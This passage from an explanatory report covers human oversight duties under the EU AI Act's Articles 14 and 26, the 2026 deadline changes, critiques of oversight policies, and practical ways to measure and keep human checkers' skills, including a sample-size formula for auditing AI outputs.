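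Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are running, according to the compliance website Agent Liability EU. The design must also help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a risk close to automation complacency. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations*. Boeing traditionally had a second person check a mechanic's work in a similar way.

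The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The accounting firm whose staff forgot how to handle fixed assets had two years of missing entries to correct. A deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period could have lost most of the records it needed for a similar correction.

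Articles 14 and 26 don't expressly require a firm to preserve skill over time. They don't require hours of practice, repeat tests or training for successors. They set no minimum number of overseers, except that two people must confirm a biometric match.

A lawyer could still argue that the duty is implied. Article 26 says that overseers must have the necessary competence, so a firm whose overseers had lost it would no longer comply. "Support" could also include time to practise. This reading is reasonable but would be hard to enforce. The same article leaves firms free to organise their own resources, and a firm could show an inspector the training certificates its overseers earned years before. The inspector would then have to prove that the skill had since gone, which is difficult when the deskilling is latent. The 90-day rule is easier to enforce because an inspector only has to count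 landings.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened Article 4 of the Act, which covers all AI systems. Article 4 used to require firms to ensure that staff had sufficient *AI literacy*, meaning enough knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Firms now need only take measures to support that knowledge and do not have to guarantee any particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin advises in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that in practice this means documenting training, without certifying individual competence. The stricter staffing duty in Article 26 kept its wording, as the updated text in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

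The European Commission has to publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. It could use them to say that deployers should retest overseers who have worked with a system for some time.

### New deadlines and older systems

Neither article applies yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments, which entered into force six days earlier, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change.

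Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers identical units sold later. For example, AI that marks growths during a colonoscopy will probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device. A private clinic that bought such a system in 2029 would have no duty under Article 26 if the design had not changed since 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

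The Commission can also limit some duties for AI in regulated products where other EU law gives equal protection. These include the duties in Article 14 but not those in Article 26. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

Much of the work described in earlier sections would fall outside the high-risk rules even if it took place in the EU, because the rules do not generally cover bookkeeping software or programming assistants. Under the amendments, AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety also does not count as a safety component. An accounting firm could therefore let all its staff forget how to check its software without breaking Article 26, although it would still be responsible for the results under tax and accounting law.

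### Can people oversee algorithms?

Even a well-enforced duty would achieve little if people cannot do what the law requires. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies and argues that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they cannot. He also thinks the policies do harm, because having an overseer makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for it.

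Workload is part of the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green, who teaches at the policy school, as saying that overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule. They may have the competence that Article 26 requires and still lack audit capacity.

Green would make government agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to present evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan.

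The best reply is that poor oversight often reflects poor working conditions, which a law can change. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority and support as well as competence, so a deployer that gave them thirty seconds per case would arguably be breaking it. People can find errors when they have the time and knowledge. The mainframe experts in Colombo and colleagues' study spotted bad AI-written summaries of COBOL code, and nearly all of the pilots in Casner's study noticed each instrument fault even without the usual warning. Someone also has to decide when to suspend a dangerous system. Removing overseers because they often fail would leave that decision to the system or to managers who know less about it.

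This reply is convincing only for an organisation that has measured how well its overseers perform under their normal workload. Green's proposal would require government agencies to provide that evidence, but the AI Act does not require it from deployers. The Act could address much of his objection by requiring deployers to report a detection rate.

### How many outputs to check

An overseer who must approve every case can quickly run out of time. An auditor can instead check a random sample of finished work, using a short calculation to work out how large the sample has to be.

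Suppose a share *p* of outputs is wrong and the checker's detection rate is *d*. The chance that a randomly chosen output is wrong and that she catches the error is *p* × *d*. The chance that she catches nothing in *n* outputs is (1 − *pd*) to the power *n*. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error, that figure can be at most 0.05, so

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *pd*)

rounded up to a whole number, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the result for two detection rates. The higher one, 87 percent, is the most that Boeing claimed for its inspections.

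| Share of outputs that are wrong | Checks needed at 87% detection | Checks needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 343 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,442 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,433 | 59,914 |

If each check takes ten minutes, 343 checks take about 57 hours and 598 take about 100. Losing skill therefore makes an audit take longer, and a firm that has not noticed the loss will check too little. If it plans 343 checks assuming a detection rate of 87 percent and the true rate is 50 percent, its chance of catching an error falls from 95 to 82 percent.

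Catching one error is a modest aim. If software produces 100,000 payslips and 1,000 are wrong, a clerk who checks 343 will find about three errors on average. The rest remain until someone works out the cause and searches for similar cases. If she finds no errors in the 343, the firm can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the payslips are wrong, provided she really does catch 87 percent of the errors in the payslips she checks.

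The formula assumes that the checker chooses outputs at random from a supply much larger than the sample, and that the error rate stays the same meanwhile. It also assumes that she is equally likely to catch every error, and that catching or missing one does not change her chance of catching the next. Real checking often breaks these assumptions.

Sampling is impractical for rare errors because the number of checks needed grows almost in proportion to their rarity. At one error in 10,000, even the better checker would need about 5,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Yet an organisation may care most about rare errors, such as a security weakness in one change among thousands. Automatic tests, or expert review of every change to the most critical parts, would be a better way to catch those.

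A sample can miss clustered errors if it is not spread as widely as the work. Suppose a company has 100 offices with 1,000 payslips each, and the software gets every payslip wrong in one office and none in the others. A clerk who samples from the whole company can use the formula unchanged. If she saves time by picking one office at random and checking 343 payslips there, she has a 1 percent chance of picking the office with the errors. Errors can also cluster in time. If they all occur in the week after a software update, even a thorough check of any other week will miss them.

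Kinds of error that the checker doesn't recognise are worse still, because she will detect none of them, however large the sample. The accountants who didn't know that a depreciation entry was necessary could have read every balance sheet without looking for one.

Expertise can make sampling more efficient. An experienced clerk who knows that software often gets pay wrong for nurses who change wards can check a larger share of their payslips. She still needs to check some payslips at random, or she would find only the kinds of error she expected.

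### Test errors, manual work and paid reserves

The sampling formula depends on a detection rate that few organisations know. They can estimate it by planting errors, as Casner and colleagues did with the faulty instruments. This takes little work, since someone only has to prepare realistic errors and keep any that the checkers miss from reaching customers. But small tests give imprecise estimates. If clerks find 8 of 10 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent, compared with about 71 to 87 percent if they find 80 of 100.

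Planted errors test clerks only on the kinds of mistake the designer thought of. An organisation can make them more realistic by copying errors from its own past and asking outsiders to invent others. The FAA's advice about unexpected exercises applies here, because clerks who know a test is coming will read more carefully than usual.

Working without AI for half a day each week takes up a tenth of a full-time clerk's hours, and she will finish fewer payslips in that time than she would with the software. An office can make up for some of this lost output by having her calculate a random sample of real payslips by hand and compare her results with the software's, which gives her practice and the office an independent check.

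The evidence for this measure is mixed. Casner's results suggest that well-learned skills can survive on little practice if they are mainly physical, while mental skills need more. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days, but their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating between aided and unaided work did not prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on what they missed. Unaided work can also harm patients, because a doctor without AI may miss growths that the AI would have marked.

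A paid reserve of retirees would be fairly cheap. Ten retirees each working five days a year would cost 50 days' pay, less than a quarter of a full-time post. The organisation would know whom to call and could teach them about changes to the system. It might also have to protect their pensions, as the American government did before 2000.

Nobody seems to have tested retirees after several years away, so there is little evidence of how well such a reserve would perform. The pilots in the 1971 study had lost mental skills after four months, but they were recently trained, and someone with decades of experience may forget more slowly. An organisation should therefore test its reservists every year instead of relying on a list of names. It could adapt how airlines treat pilots who have missed the 90-day limit, and have returning experts handle a few difficult cases under supervision before a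 current expert certifies them to work alone.

Mentoring before departure costs more per expert. If an experienced clerk stays six months longer to work beside her successor, the office pays an extra half-year's salary, less the value of any useful work the two get done. The evidence for mentoring comes mainly from cases where it did not happen. Many of Canada's pay advisors, for example, began looking for other jobs as soon as they received their notices. An employer therefore needs to arrange mentoring before it announces cuts. It also needs juniors to mentor, and they have to keep practising what they learn. An organisation that misses the chance may have to recall its experts to teach, as Ford did with some of its returning engineers.
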